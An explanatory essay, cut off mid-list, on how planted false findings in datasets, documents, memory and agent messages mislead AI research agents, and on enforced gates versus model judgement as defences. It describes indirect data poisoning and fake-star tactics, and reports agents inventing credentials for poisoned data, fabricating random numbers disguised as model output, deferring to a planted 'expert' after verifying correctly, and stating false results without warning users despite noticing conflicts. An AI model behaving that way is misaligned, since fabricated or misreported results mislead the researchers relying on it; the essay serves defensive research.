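# Enforced rules versus model judgement as defences against planted false findings in AI research agents

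## Planted false findings and the two ways to resist them

A research agent is an AI system, built on a language model, that carries out several steps of research by itself, such as searching the literature, fetching data, writing and running analysis code, and drafting the report. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, count a system as an agent if it chooses the next action within at least one stage of the work. The agent's conclusions depend on what it has read, so a false result in its reading can reappear in its report as part of the agent's own analysis. If somebody put the false result there, it is a planted false finding.

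There are two broad ways to defend a research agent against a planted false finding. A designer can trust the model to notice that something is wrong, or leave the decision to rules that the model cannot override. Such outside checks seem to be rare. Among 24 working systems, Ding and colleagues found nine that use their results to choose the next step. A physical measurement determined that choice in only one of the nine, a materials platform from 2020 that predates language-model agents. The count is rough because two coders agreed on a system's level of autonomy only half the time.

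### Where a false finding gets in

Planted false findings can reach a research agent through a dataset or a document. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested the dataset route in *Distributed Denial of Science*, using altered copies of real datasets. For documents, *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) measures how often agents that search for evidence and write long reports adopt a false conclusion from material that merely looks credible.

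A less obvious route for false findings is the notes that agents store for later use. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* that when an agent reads a stored claim, rewords it and writes it back, the store appears to hold two sources. Telling repetition from independent support requires a record of which claims derive from which.

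False findings can also arrive in messages from other agents. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) counts it as a failure when an agent repeats a colleague's false claim or silently builds on it, as when a team goes ahead because one member falsely reported that somebody had patched a vulnerability. A single fabrication can spread by several of these routes. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes claims that move through messages, private memory and articles that other agents later find by search.

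Attackers plant falsehoods to make people believe them, but experimenters also plant them to measure error rates, which they can't compute without knowing the right answers. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), some agents receive a false passage as extra context, with no warning. The controls are a true passage in the same style, an irrelevant passage, and filler text of the same length. Without them, a drop in accuracy might only mean that extra text distracts the model.

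To the agent, a false finding planted by a tester can look identical to one planted by an attacker. But a defence that catches every planted error in a test may still fail against an attacker, because the test includes only errors the tester thought of, and an attacker who knows the defence will look for a different one.

### Four degrees of reliance on the model

At one extreme, the model judges unaided. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, gave a coding agent a particle-physics simulation and, in five runs, a background section that falsely said electrons deliver a larger share of their light in the earliest moments than muons do. All five runs computed the share, found it about twice as large for muons at the distances where the data were good, and rejected the statement. This result clearly favours judgement, though the task had told the agent to compute the quantity that exposed the error. One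 of the five runs then chose a different measure and defended it with a claim about the physics that its own tables contradicted.

The next level of defence is to tell the model to be careful. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* finds that agents adopt fewer false conclusions when prompts ask for verification throughout the work, but they still adopt some.

A fixed checklist goes further, because the model has to carry out named steps. *The Little Scientist* (2026) makes its agent fill in a worksheet comparing its predictions with what happened, and reports that prompting alone was insufficient while forcing the steps gave more coherent work. Eulig tried a mandatory five-step procedure that included a challenge to the agent's own conclusions. With an open-ended prompt, three of five runs of Claude Opus 4.6 backed a plausible result with wrong physics. With the procedure, none of five did. But two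 Gemini 2.5 models, with one run each, both made that mistake while following the procedure. Seven runs cannot establish a rate, and the procedure also fixed which distances the agent had to examine, which may partly explain the improvement. The runs do show that a checklist that helps one model may not help another, since the model still fills in the answers and can write "no problem found".

At one extreme, code decides whether to accept a result. *OmniScientist* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose experimental results are accepted only if a program passes the record. The program rejects a report that has no metric, has no successful run behind it, or contains a number missing from the code's real output. The agent must also have loaded the dataset from disk. If there are two or more p-values, the program corrects them for all the tests the agent ran, including those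 it later demoted, and the headline claim must come from the analyses that held up. The agent may try again within a limit of 50 steps, but it cannot overturn a rejection by arguing.

This is enforcement in code. The program is a gate, a check that a claim must pass before the system may store it, build on it or report it. But if someone has doctored the dataset, every number computed from it will still trace to real output, so the gate will pass it. The evaluation also does not establish how much the gate helps. Li, Fei and colleagues score the finished papers for quality, and they note that the tracing rule does not directly change the text that the judges grade.

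### One finding, three kinds of rule

Suppose a chemistry team's agents share a notebook that contains the line "The additive raises yield by 12%, p = 0.003," but the additive does nothing.

The p-value makes the line look authoritative. *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (2016) informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of data at least as extreme as those observed. Here the model is that the additive makes no difference. If that were true and the test's assumptions held, an experiment of this size would show a gap of 12% or more about three times in a thousand. People tend to misread this as a 0.3% chance that the claim is false.

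The figure in the notebook is only text, so it doesn't prove that anyone ran the experiment, or that whoever ran it stopped at one analysis. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same US health survey and opposite goals. The first had to find that people with more vitamin D report less depression, and the second had to find no link. Both had to use defensible methods. The first got p = 0.0006 and the second got p = 0.855.

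Structural enforcement makes a forbidden step impossible. For example, the agents' account might have no permission to mark a question as settled, so that only a fresh experiment can settle it, using batches whose results the agents cannot see beforehand. Those results are held-out data, which are used only to test a claim and not to form it. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) has a similar rule that exploratory runs cannot close a question, because the material that suggested a hypothesis cannot also confirm it. The notebook line can therefore only prompt an experiment. However, structure alone does not determine what the experiment must show.

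Statistical enforcement checks the claim against new data. Someone fixes the test and the threshold, say p below 0.01, before the new batches arrive. A program then compares yields with and without the additive, finds a gain of 1% with p = 0.4, and rejects the claim. It never uses the notebook's figure of 0.003. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) joins structural and statistical enforcement in its title, and the two need each other, since a threshold means little if the agent can rerun the test until it passes. Even together, they don't stop a falsifier who can alter the new measurements, because the false claim will then pass with a p-value below the threshold.

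The notebook still records a 12% effect, while the new batches show none. Evidence precedence resolves this conflict by ranking types of evidence in a fixed order. For example, an independent measurement might outrank a stored claim, which in turn outranks a colleague's message. The new measurements then override the notebook line even if five agents have repeated it and one has called it well established. Li, Wang and colleagues test a simple related rule, a gate that admits a claim to shared memory only if it has fresh support from an authoritative type of source and nothing contradicts it. Ranking evidence this way works only if the evidence is labelled correctly. If an attacker can get the notebook line filed as a measurement, the rule will protect the false claim.

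### What a defence lets through, and what it loses

A gate that refused everything would stop the additive claim too, so judging any defence requires at least two numbers. The false acceptance rate is the share of false claims the system accepts, and recovery is the share of true claims it accepts. The names vary between papers. *CONFIRM* (2026), a system for checking neuroimaging claims, pairs recovery with "false support", and Li, Wang and colleagues refer to true and false admissions.

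Someone who reads the accepted claims wants to know how many of them are wrong. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false claims among those accepted. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) shows that the FDR can be far higher than the test's false positive rate. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 experiments concern real effects. With the usual threshold of p = 0.05, a test that detects 80% of real effects yields 80 true positives and 45 false ones, so 36% of the positive results are false.

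The same arithmetic works for claims that reach an agent. Let there be 1,000, of which the additive claim is one, and let 100 be true. An LLM judge, meaning a language model that decides whether to accept each claim, accepts 80% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. A strict gate accepts 40% and 2%. (These rates are invented.)

| | LLM judge | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted, of 100 | 80 | 40 |
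| False claims accepted, of 900 | 270 | 18 |
| Recovery | 80% | 40% |
| False acceptance rate | 30% | 2% |
| False share of accepted claims | 77% | 31% |

The judge recovers a respectable share of the true findings, but more than three quarters of what it passes is false. For the gate, that proportion is much lower, at nearly a third, though this may still surprise readers who have seen only the 2% figure. The gate also loses 60 true findings, 40 more than the judge.

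In this example, the gate separates true claims from false ones better than simply accepting fewer claims would. Randomly discarding half of the judge's accepted claims would leave 40 true and 135 false ones. Recovery would then match the gate's, but the false share would still be 77%. Both recovery and the false share are needed to show this difference.

The false share also depends on something that no defence controls. With *t* for the proportion of incoming claims that are true, *r* for recovery and *a* for the false acceptance rate, it is

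(1 − *t*) × *a* / [(1 − *t*) × *a* + *t* × *r*].

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) similarly argues that the odds of a finding in a scientific field being true depend on the ratio of real to absent relationships among those researchers test. If 500 of the 1,000 claims were true, the judge's false share would fall to 27% and the gate's to about 5%. If a planter instead added 900 false claims to the original thousand, the judge's false share would rise to 87% and the gate's to 47%, even with both defences unchanged and the new claims no more convincing than the old ones.

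Colquhoun (2015), in *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)*, regretted using "false discovery rate" for a single test, because statisticians also use the term, with the same definition, for procedures that correct for many tests.

### The case for rules and the case for judgement

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, makes the case for both rules and judgement, though for conduct in general rather than research. According to the document, clear rules are predictable, make violations easier to spot, do not rely on anyone's good sense and are harder to get around by manipulation. However, they cannot cover every situation, and judgement can adapt to the ones they miss.

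The best evidence on manipulation comes from Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*. They had four language models judge finished agent work, with tools to run code and query databases. They then added one false sentence stating that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and found requirements unmet or, in the reverse version, all met. Depending on the model and dataset, the sentence overturned up to 40% of the verdicts the judge had got right without it. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then deferred to the supposed expert and failed the work.

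In 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge checked, reached the right conclusion and then gave way, according to a language model's classification. Assertions moved the judge far more than requests to check something, and "definitely" moved it more than "might". The sentence had about half the effect when Brown and colleagues placed it in the middle of the record instead of in the instructions. Planted findings usually appear mid-record, so the headline figure probably overstates the danger they pose. However, *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) finds that ordinary plausible explanations shift verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion, so misleading a judge takes no special skill.

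Persuasion doesn't affect a program that compares a p-value with 0.01, which returns the same result whoever signed the note. But persuasion can still influence a model's earlier choices about which claims to submit or how to label a source.

Part of the case for judgement is that someone has to notice a trick before there can be a rule against it. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), on agents in the Earth sciences, reports that after failed downloads some agents generated random numbers and stored them in variables named like model output. The code checker now halts on that pattern. Rules can also reject true claims. One agent in the same paper put an inland city about 392 kilometres from the coast, a figure that was roughly right but appeared nowhere in its data. A rule requiring a source for every number would have removed it.

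Models can also be good at finding errors. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), experimenters inserted errors into records of the system's work, and an auditor located them with an F1 score of 96.5%. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were correct. Errors inserted for a test may be easier to find than natural errors or errors planted by an attacker who has studied the auditor.

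Enforced rules and model judgement can be combined in one check. Eulig proposes turning the agent's stated explanation into a prediction for a setting that the agent did not use as support, then checking that prediction against the simulator. Only the first step requires judgement. This check and a companion recomputation together flagged all seven cases of wrong physics in the study, but Eulig designed both after seeing the cases, and a wrong explanation that happens to predict correctly would still pass.

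## Poisoned datasets in public repositories

The agents in Eulig's study could expose a false statement because they could compute the true value with a simulator. An agent that takes its data from public repositories has only the files it downloads, and almost anyone can upload a file to platforms such as Kaggle or GitHub. Gyevnár and colleagues tested what happens when one of those files is an altered copy of a real dataset. The attacker uploads the copy, which contains no hidden commands, and waits for somebody's agent to find it. The researchers call this indirect data poisoning because the attacker has no access to the agent, its model's training data, or the scientist using the agent.

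### The experiment

The experiment covered five topics of social interest: discrimination in hiring, the link between immigration and fertility in Europe, police stops of Black drivers in Philadelphia, the safety of autonomous vehicles in California, and whether generative AI reduces people's motivation for later tasks. For each topic, Gyevnár and colleagues downloaded existing data and made two poisoned versions that pointed to opposite false conclusions. For instance, the original hiring data showed no significant recent change in the gap between callbacks to majority and minority applicants. One poisoned version showed the gap widening since 2021, and the other showed it narrowing. Each poisoned version combined false data with a misleading description, but the experimenters wrote no fake papers to support it.

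A model might accept a falsehood simply because it already expected something like it. The opposite versions help test this explanation, which becomes less likely if agents accept both versions about equally often.

The experiment tested three agents that were frontier systems at the time: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (running Gemini 3.1 Pro). Each received three prompts per topic. The minimal prompt asked for research on the topic in one neutral sentence. The targeted prompt added some direction on method, and the critical prompt asked for a critical analysis that weighed earlier findings and possible sources of bias. None of the prompts mentioned a dataset. One author poisoned the data while another independently wrote the prompts, so the attacker did not know what the scientist would ask. Five repeats of every combination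 gave 3 × 5 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 450 runs.

Gyevnár and colleagues stored the false data in private repositories to keep it off the open internet. A search tool listed these repositories alongside public datasets and made them look public to the agents. The agents had instructions to try this tool before searching the wider web, which may have made them more likely to find the poisoned files. In spot checks without that instruction, agents still looked for datasets, but this doesn't show how often they would have found the poisoned ones.

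A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the results and classified each run. One author also labelled 45 runs by hand, and the two sets of labels agreed well (Cohen's κ of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

### How often the agents believed the data

The agents retrieved the poisoned dataset in 84.22% of runs. In 49.56%, they reported its false results without a caveat or any sign of suspicion. This figure includes runs with either false statistics or a false conclusion, so it is only an approximate measure of how often the agents stated the attacker's intended conclusion. In a further 9.78%, they reported false results with a caveat or partial detection.

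False results got through at similar rates whether the data exaggerated the original finding (58.22% of runs) or contradicted it (60.44%), and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.70). The agents were apparently not just accepting whichever version they already believed.

The agents flagged a problem in only 27 of 450 runs (6%). In 23 of those, the agent attributed the problem to faulty methods or reporting, and in the other four it recognised deliberate manipulation. The fertility data came with a description full of unsupported causal claims. Some agents noticed that the claims were baseless, but they focused on the difference between correlation and causation and did not ask why anyone had written them.

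Gemini passed on false results without a caveat in 62.0% of its runs, Claude in 55.33% and Codex in 31.33%. Codex also flagged problems most often, in 11.33% of its runs, against 4.67% for Claude and 2.0% for Gemini. But Codex passed on uncaveated false results in 46 fewer runs than Gemini and flagged problems in only 14 more, so most of the difference must come from runs in which Codex did not find the data, did not rely on it, or added a caveat without suspecting a problem.

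The rate of uncaveated false results also varied by topic, from 35.56% for autonomous vehicles to 68.89% for generative AI and motivation. Gyevnár and colleagues note that some prompts on vehicles and fertility told agents to look for problems of comparison or causality, while the motivation question is new and its literature unsettled. This explanation is reasonable, but they offered it after seeing the results. The topics also differed in data, hosting platform and form of poisoning, so it is hard to isolate a cause.

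All five topics are social questions without a firm consensus, and all the data came in tables. An agent might resist a false dataset better in a field where it has strong prior knowledge, such as basic chemistry, and worse in a specialised field where few people could spot the error. The 49.56% rate therefore applies to these particular files and is not an estimate of how often poisoned datasets succeed in general.

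### What a critical prompt changed

Asking for critical research reduced the share of runs that ended in a false conclusion from 61.33% with the minimal prompt to 26.67% with the critical prompt. But the agents did not become reliably better at recognising the manipulation. They flagged it in 3.33% of runs with the minimal prompt, 8.67% with the targeted prompt and 6.0% with the critical prompt.

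Gyevnár and colleagues conclude that prompts change which dataset an agent retrieves, but not what it recognises as poisoned. Their figures support the point about recognition better than the point about retrieval. Compared with the minimal prompt, the critical prompt reduced retrieval from 136 of 150 runs to 115, and false conclusions from 92 to 40. If agents that downloaded the file had drawn the false conclusion as often with the critical prompt as with the minimal one, there would have been about 78 false conclusions. Lower retrieval therefore accounts for roughly 14 of the reduction of 52. The other 38 came from agents that downloaded the data but did not draw the false conclusion.

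The agents' reasons for dropping the data had little to do with authenticity. Sometimes an agent noted that the dataset had not been peer-reviewed. More often it decided that the data lacked statistical power or did not suit the causal question in the prompt. Checking for such weaknesses is sensible research practice, but it would also exclude a genuine dataset that had them and would let through a false one that suited the question.

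When agents failed to find the poisoned data, it was often by luck. One agent searched for "fertility" and got so many results that the poisoned file was lost among them, while another missed it because its query was very specific. Gyevnár and colleagues expect attackers to make their files easier to find, much as website owners try to rank higher in search engines. Agents would then lose whatever protection they get from the files being hard to find.

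Some agents trusted the poisoned copy even when they had also retrieved the genuine dataset. They repeated the claim in the misleading descriptions that the original data had methodological flaws, and they invented credentials for the copy. One agent called it pre-registered, meaning that the researchers had publicly fixed their plan in advance, and another said that a peer-reviewed paper citing the original also cited the copy. Agents also explained surprising results by mixing real literature with the attacker's description, which makes it hard for a reader to trace the error to its source.

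When two datasets conflict, an agent needs a reason to prefer one, and here the attacker supplied it. A fixed ranking of evidence could have prevented this, for example by not counting an uploader's own remarks against another dataset, but the agents had no such rule.

### A persona and an audit

Gyevnár and colleagues then tested two defences in another 450 runs, 150 for each of three conditions. The baseline repeated the minimal prompt, in case the companies had updated their models since the first experiment. In the persona condition, they used the system prompt to tell the agent to be an intellectually honest, statistically rigorous and critical scientist. The audit condition kept this persona and added instructions for checking where each dataset came from and whether it could be trusted.

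| Share of runs | Baseline | Scientist persona | Persona and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used the poisoned data | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| False statistics or conclusion, with or without a caveat | 77.33% | 55.33% | 8.67% |
| Agent flagged a problem | 8.0% | 30.67% | 77.33% |

With the persona, 16.67% of runs still produced false results without any caveat. None of the 150 runs with the audit did, although the true rate could still be about 2%.

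The two defences worked at different stages. Agents with the persona used the poisoned data almost as often as the baseline agents, but they were less willing to draw conclusions from it, and only 24% of their runs ended in a false conclusion. The audit stopped most agents from using the data after they had downloaded it. When explaining what was wrong, agents fully recognised the manipulation in 58.67% of runs with the audit, compared with 14.0% with the persona.

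Still, agents in the audit condition used the poisoned data in 60 of 150 runs. In 13 of those, false results reached the output with a caveat or a partial detection attached. In the other 47, the agent either recognised the manipulation outright or kept the false results out of its work. The zero in the headline result therefore means that whenever false results got through, the agent had expressed at least some doubt about them, not that the audit kept the data out. A reader who copies a number from such a report without the caveat will still spread the false finding.

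The study also can't separate the effects of the audit's different parts. The audit's instructions asked agents to consider whether somebody had manipulated the data on purpose, which is a strong hint in an experiment where the data was always manipulated. No group of agents received this warning without the other checks, or the checks without the persona.

The audit advised against using an original, unpoisoned dataset in three cases, a false positive rate of 2.0% according to Gyevnár and colleagues. Those datasets contained real statistical oddities. The low rate is reassuring, but a poisoned dataset was available to the agent in every run. In ordinary use, an agent would mostly encounter genuine data, often messier than the few originals in this study, and the audit could reject more valid findings.

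### The five checks

The audit consists of five separate checks, which the agent carries out in parallel before combining them into an overall score:

- look for at least one credible publication that uses the dataset;
- look at social markers such as stars, downloads and citations;
- compute simple statistics, such as the range, mean and median, and look for anomalies;
- retrieve other datasets on the same or a similar topic and compare their scale, distributions and structure;
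- consider whether somebody may have manipulated the data to distort the results.

Gyevnár and colleagues examined which checks mattered most by fitting a logistic regression that predicted whether the agent would finally label a dataset high-risk from the scores it had given on the individual checks. The odds ratio for a check is the factor by which the odds of a high-risk label change with the score on that check when the other scores stay the same. The largest odds ratios were about 648 for consistency with other datasets, 145 for statistical anomalies, 33 for supporting papers and 30 for social markers. The explicit caution about poisoning was not among the strongest predictors, though judging by the agents' logs, it seems to have made them consider manipulation at all.

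If an agent would otherwise give a high-risk label 1% of the time, an odds ratio of 30 raises that to 23%, and one of 648 raises it to 87%. Ratios this large usually arise when a bad score on a check almost always comes with a high-risk label, so their exact size is unreliable. The ranking is more informative, and it shows that agents gave most weight to evidence from the data themselves and less to other people's apparent approval.

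However, the same agent produced both the scores and the label, so the regression describes how agents reached their verdicts but doesn't measure how well each check separates poisoned data from genuine data. An agent that was already suspicious might have marked the dataset down on several checks at once. An ablation that removed one check at a time would better test what each contributes.

### A fixed procedure with the model as judge

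The audit belongs with the checklists described earlier, because it sets the steps but leaves the answers to the model. It is a text file that the agent reads. The agent decides what to search for, which papers are credible, which related datasets make a fair comparison, how bad an anomaly is and how to combine the five scores. No program stops the agent from opening a dataset it has just called high-risk.

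The results show that this discretion matters, since the three agents hardly agreed on which runs to flag. Their agreement (Fleiss' κ, which has the same scale as Cohen's but allows more than two judges) was −0.13 with the persona and only 0.16 with the audit. They also did poorly on different topics. Across the three conditions, Claude fully recognised the manipulation in 63.33% of runs on motivation and 30.0% on hiring, while Codex did so in 56.67% of runs on hiring and 30.0% on traffic stops.

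Disagreement among the three agents can be useful. If a flag from any one of them is enough to mark a run as poisoned, detection rises by 41.33 percentage points to 72% with the persona, and by 18.67 points to 96% with the audit. But a single false alarm would then also be enough to reject a genuine dataset, and Gyevnár and colleagues do not report how many would be rejected this way.

They trace the three false positives to the way agents weighed and combined the checks, and suggest better methods of combining scores. Alternatively, a program could do this step instead of the model. It would calculate the simple statistics, apply a fixed rule to the scores and refuse to load any file that fails. The model would still have to decide whether a paper is credible or two datasets are comparable, but it could no longer find a problem and then use the data anyway. Nobody has yet shown how this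 would perform on these datasets, but there is room for it to help, since agents with the audit used the poisoned data in 40% of runs.

### Trust that an attacker can forge

The audit faced an attacker who made fairly little effort. The experimenters gave the poisoned datasets no fake publications, and the attack worked without any, so two of the audit's checks, on papers and on social markers, had no forgeries to detect. Gyevnár told the Hungarian news site Qubit (*Magyar kutató figyelmeztet*, 2026) that the audit relies on signals such as GitHub stars and download counts, which are easy to manipulate.

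Such signals are already bought and sold. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched GitHub's records for suspicious patterns, such as groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same repositories within a short time. For the period from July 2019 to December 2024, they found 6.0 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 repositories with fake-star campaigns. Most of the fake stars promoted short-lived repositories that spread malware. The stars attracted real attention for less than two months, which makes them a poor way to build a lasting reputation. That may not matter for data poisoning, because an agent needs to find the file only once.

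A dataset's popularity can also mislead researchers when there is no known attacker. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two Kaggle datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, that came with no information about when, where, why or how they were collected. They could not verify that either was authentic. Yet they found 125 studies that had built clinical prediction models on the two datasets, 86 review articles that cited the models, and evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice. According to QUT (2026), Gibson's university in Queensland, the datasets met none of nine criteria for documenting where data come from, and journals have retracted seven of the articles.

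An agent that looked for credible publications using these datasets would have found plenty. Human researchers also treated such publications as evidence that the data were credible. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026) reports that one author, when challenged, cited 25 other articles that had used the same data. The journal later retracted that author's paper. Several other papers gave a source for the stroke data, but they disagreed. Some named clinics in Bangladesh, and another named health records from the consultancy McKinsey. The agent that called a poisoned dataset pre-registered made a similar mistake.

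Checking the data would have given a different answer. Retraction Watch notes that the datasets contained thousands of duplicated patient records and very few missing values, which is unusual for real patient data. A dataset can therefore seem trustworthy because published papers have used it, yet suspect because of its statistical anomalies, and the outcome depends on how the agent weighs the two. The regression suggests that the agents would give more weight to the anomalies, which would be correct in this case.

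But an attacker can learn to pass statistical tests too. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 12 datasets for fictional eye studies and ran 304 forensic tests on them, of which 103 (33.9%) found signs of fabrication. The researchers then used these results to write more detailed instructions for the model and had it produce 12 new datasets. Only 14 of 304 tests (4.6%) found signs of fabrication in the new set, and four of the datasets passed as authentic. These tests were more thorough than the audit's quick look at ranges and averages. The poisoned datasets in the audit experiment were also partly genuine, which could leave fewer traces than inventing everything.

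*Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026) likewise warns that fabricated patient records can be plausible enough to avoid automated flags. But it also cites an audit in which editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined patient-level data from 153 submitted trials and found false data in 44% of them. Statistical checks are therefore useful, but passing them doesn't prove that the data are real.

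Comparing a dataset with others should be the hardest check to defeat, because an attacker can't normally change data that other people hold. But it works only if independent data on the same question exist and the agent finds them. An attacker could weaken it by uploading several datasets that agree with one another, and Gyevnár and colleagues expect more advanced attackers to combine several attacks. Even when the check works, it shows only that two datasets differ, not which one is false. Some agents went wrong at this point and doubted the genuine data.

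Their longer-term proposal is to record the origin of data in a form that others can verify, such as certificates from trusted third parties. A program could check a certificate before the agent opened the file, so a persuasive description would not affect the check. Public platforms are some way from this. Kaggle told Retraction Watch that it relies on its users to report where their data come from. A certificate would be only as reliable as the organisation that issued it. It could show that a named hospital had released a dataset and that nobody had altered it since, but the hospital's measurements could still be wrong.

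## Misleading documents in web research and knowledge bases

An agent auditing a dataset can look for anomalies in the numbers, but a document may contain only a conclusion and a few supporting figures, so the agent has to check other sources to find out whether they are true. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* tests how well agents do this by putting false documents among their sources and counting how many finished reports adopt the false conclusion.

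### Making and checking the documents

The experiment used 100 research questions from an existing benchmark. For each one, a language model (DeepSeek-V4 Pro) invented a specific false conclusion that included numbers. One question was how to model an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. The false conclusion was that a chemistry program has a new setting that solves the problem, improves accuracy by at least 17.3% and is already used by 92% of research groups in the field.

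The model then wrote documents supporting each conclusion. It attributed them to 15 invented institutions, five each of high, medium and low standing, and used four styles: academic paper, news article, blog and social media post. These combinations allow 60 documents per question, or 6,000 in all, of which 5,933 passed the checks.

Five language models with web search checked every document. If any model rated the central claim as real, the generator rewrote the document, and the researchers kept only documents whose central claim all five judged false. They also checked all 100 conclusions by hand against primary sources, official records or peer-reviewed literature. This manual check was stricter, because the models were allowed to call a claim false if they found no support for it, while the human checkers needed either a direct contradiction or a gap in a record that ought to be complete.

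DeepSeek-V4 Pro also graded the reports. A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it gave that conclusion as its own answer, so quoting it or treating it as uncertain did not count. On a random sample of 300 reports, the grades matched those of human annotators 99.7% of the time.

### How often the reports were wrong

The researchers tested seven configurations. Six came from pairing two open-source research frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models: DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. The seventh was Google's Gemini Deep Research. The researchers could not alter Gemini's search process, so they gave it the false documents as local files, and it could still search online. An agent may have more reason to trust files from its user, which makes the Gemini results hard to compare with the others.

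Without false documents, none of the six open-source configurations reached any of the false conclusions. With one false document, they adopted a false conclusion in 54.7% of their reports on average. Three false documents raised this to 61.0%, and adding more did not raise it further. Gemini adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one false document and 54% with three.

Appearances also influenced the agents. For the open-source configurations, adoption fell from 61.0% to 46.2% when the same claims came from institutions of low rather than high standing, although all the institutions were invented. It fell to 37.5% when the claims came in social media posts instead of papers, but the posts were also much shorter and had less room for evidence.

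An agent can adopt fewer false conclusions because it retrieves fewer false documents, rather than because it has better judgement. With Intern-S1-Pro, WebThinker adopted the false conclusion in 55% of reports and DeerFlow in 76%. But WebThinker retrieved a false document for only 72% of the questions, compared with 94% for DeerFlow. Once they had retrieved one, their adoption rates were much closer, at 76.4% and 80.9%. WebThinker's advantage therefore came mostly from missing the documents, much as some agents in the dataset experiment were unaffected because their searches did not find the poisoned file.

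### The effect of timing

In a separate test, *Is Deep Research Reliable?* varied when the documents arrived. Average adoption was 40.5% when they were in the first list of search results, 44.2% when they could appear in later searches, and 85.5% when they were at the end of the last list, just before the agent wrote its report. WebThinker's rate changed the most, rising from 27.7% at the start to 87.7% at the end.

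The researchers suggest that an agent with more work ahead of it may find evidence that challenges or displaces an early falsehood. The figures fit this explanation, but the midway condition is a poor comparison because its documents appeared only if they matched a query, whereas those in the final condition were certain to appear. Comparing the start and end conditions is fairer because the researchers put the documents straight into a list of results in both.

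If that explanation is right, early resistance is weak evidence that an agent can reject a false claim when it sees one. It also suggests that designers should check claims as they enter the final report, since an earlier check would miss any that arrive late.

### Checks before and after the research

The researchers tested two defences on DeerFlow, using paper-style documents from high-standing institutions. The first was an instruction, added to the question, to treat retrieved information as unverified and to rely on an important claim only if a primary source or independent reliable sources supported it.

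The other defence checked the report after it was finished. A second agent, running on the same model, listed the report's important claims and searched for evidence on each. It kept the claims it found supported, corrected those it found contradicted, and qualified or removed the rest.

| Reports adopting the false conclusion | Best result among the three models | Intern-S1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 60% | 76% |
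| Instruction before research | 37% | 57% |
| Claim-by-claim check afterwards | 20% | 58% |
| Both | 15% | 62% |

Both defences helped every model, but Intern-S1-Pro had the highest adoption rate in every condition. It also did slightly worse with the two defences together than with either alone. The difference was four or five reports in 100, which could be chance. Another plausible explanation is that the second agent, which searched the same contaminated sources as the first, found the false document again and counted it as support.

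The paper reports no recovery figure, so the defences may also have removed or weakened true claims.

### Why agents adopt claims that they can flag

Five models judged every document false, including the three that later ran the research agents. So the same model could reject a document when judging it but adopt its conclusion when writing a report.

Part of the explanation is that the tasks were different. The judging model only had to decide whether the central claim of one document was real, and it was told to search for evidence and warned about forged web addresses. A research agent has to answer a broader question from many pages and isn't asked for a verdict on each one. The unanimous verdicts are also weak evidence of how well the models judge, because the researchers rewrote or dropped any document that didn't get one. They do not report how often the models would have called a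 genuine document false.

Research agents may also stop looking too soon. In *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 tasks, the agent has to work out each answer from scattered records, for example by finding which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered every shipment on time. Adding one ordinary-looking page that stated a wrong answer outright reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.7% to 15.7%, although all the true records were still there.

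GPT-5.4 found at least one true record in every task, but with the false page present it averaged 4.5 searches instead of 7.1 and found a complete set of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. When the researchers gave it all the records along with the false page, it answered 91 of 100 tasks correctly, so it could usually resolve the conflict once it had the evidence. But in two of three runs that the researchers examined closely, the agent gave the false answer after receiving evidence against it.

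Agents sometimes write down the right answer and then report the wrong one. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered what tools returned to 14 models. When the search results were plausible but false, the models adopted the falsehood in 68.0% of cases on average. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, did so about half the time on a smaller set of questions.

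The researchers also altered the output of a calculator-like tool and read the reasoning from runs in which two Qwen models reported the wrong number. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of these runs and stated the correct value in 64% to 73%. Yet across all models, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted a false search result or calculation included a warning to the user. An instruction to verify conflicting results reduced adoption of false search results from 75.4% to 70.0% in six models.

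In these systems, nothing obliges the agent to act on its doubts, whereas a gate would refuse any claim that had failed a check.

### What an agent is able to refute

Judgement can only work if the agent has some basis for rejecting a claim. Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, examined this with AI security agents, which consult public write-ups about software weaknesses. They gave agents false write-ups and recorded whether the agents' plans came to depend on them. They then sorted the claims into three classes:

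- **Code-verifiable** claims concern something in the material at hand, such as the program's source code. Adoption was close to zero.
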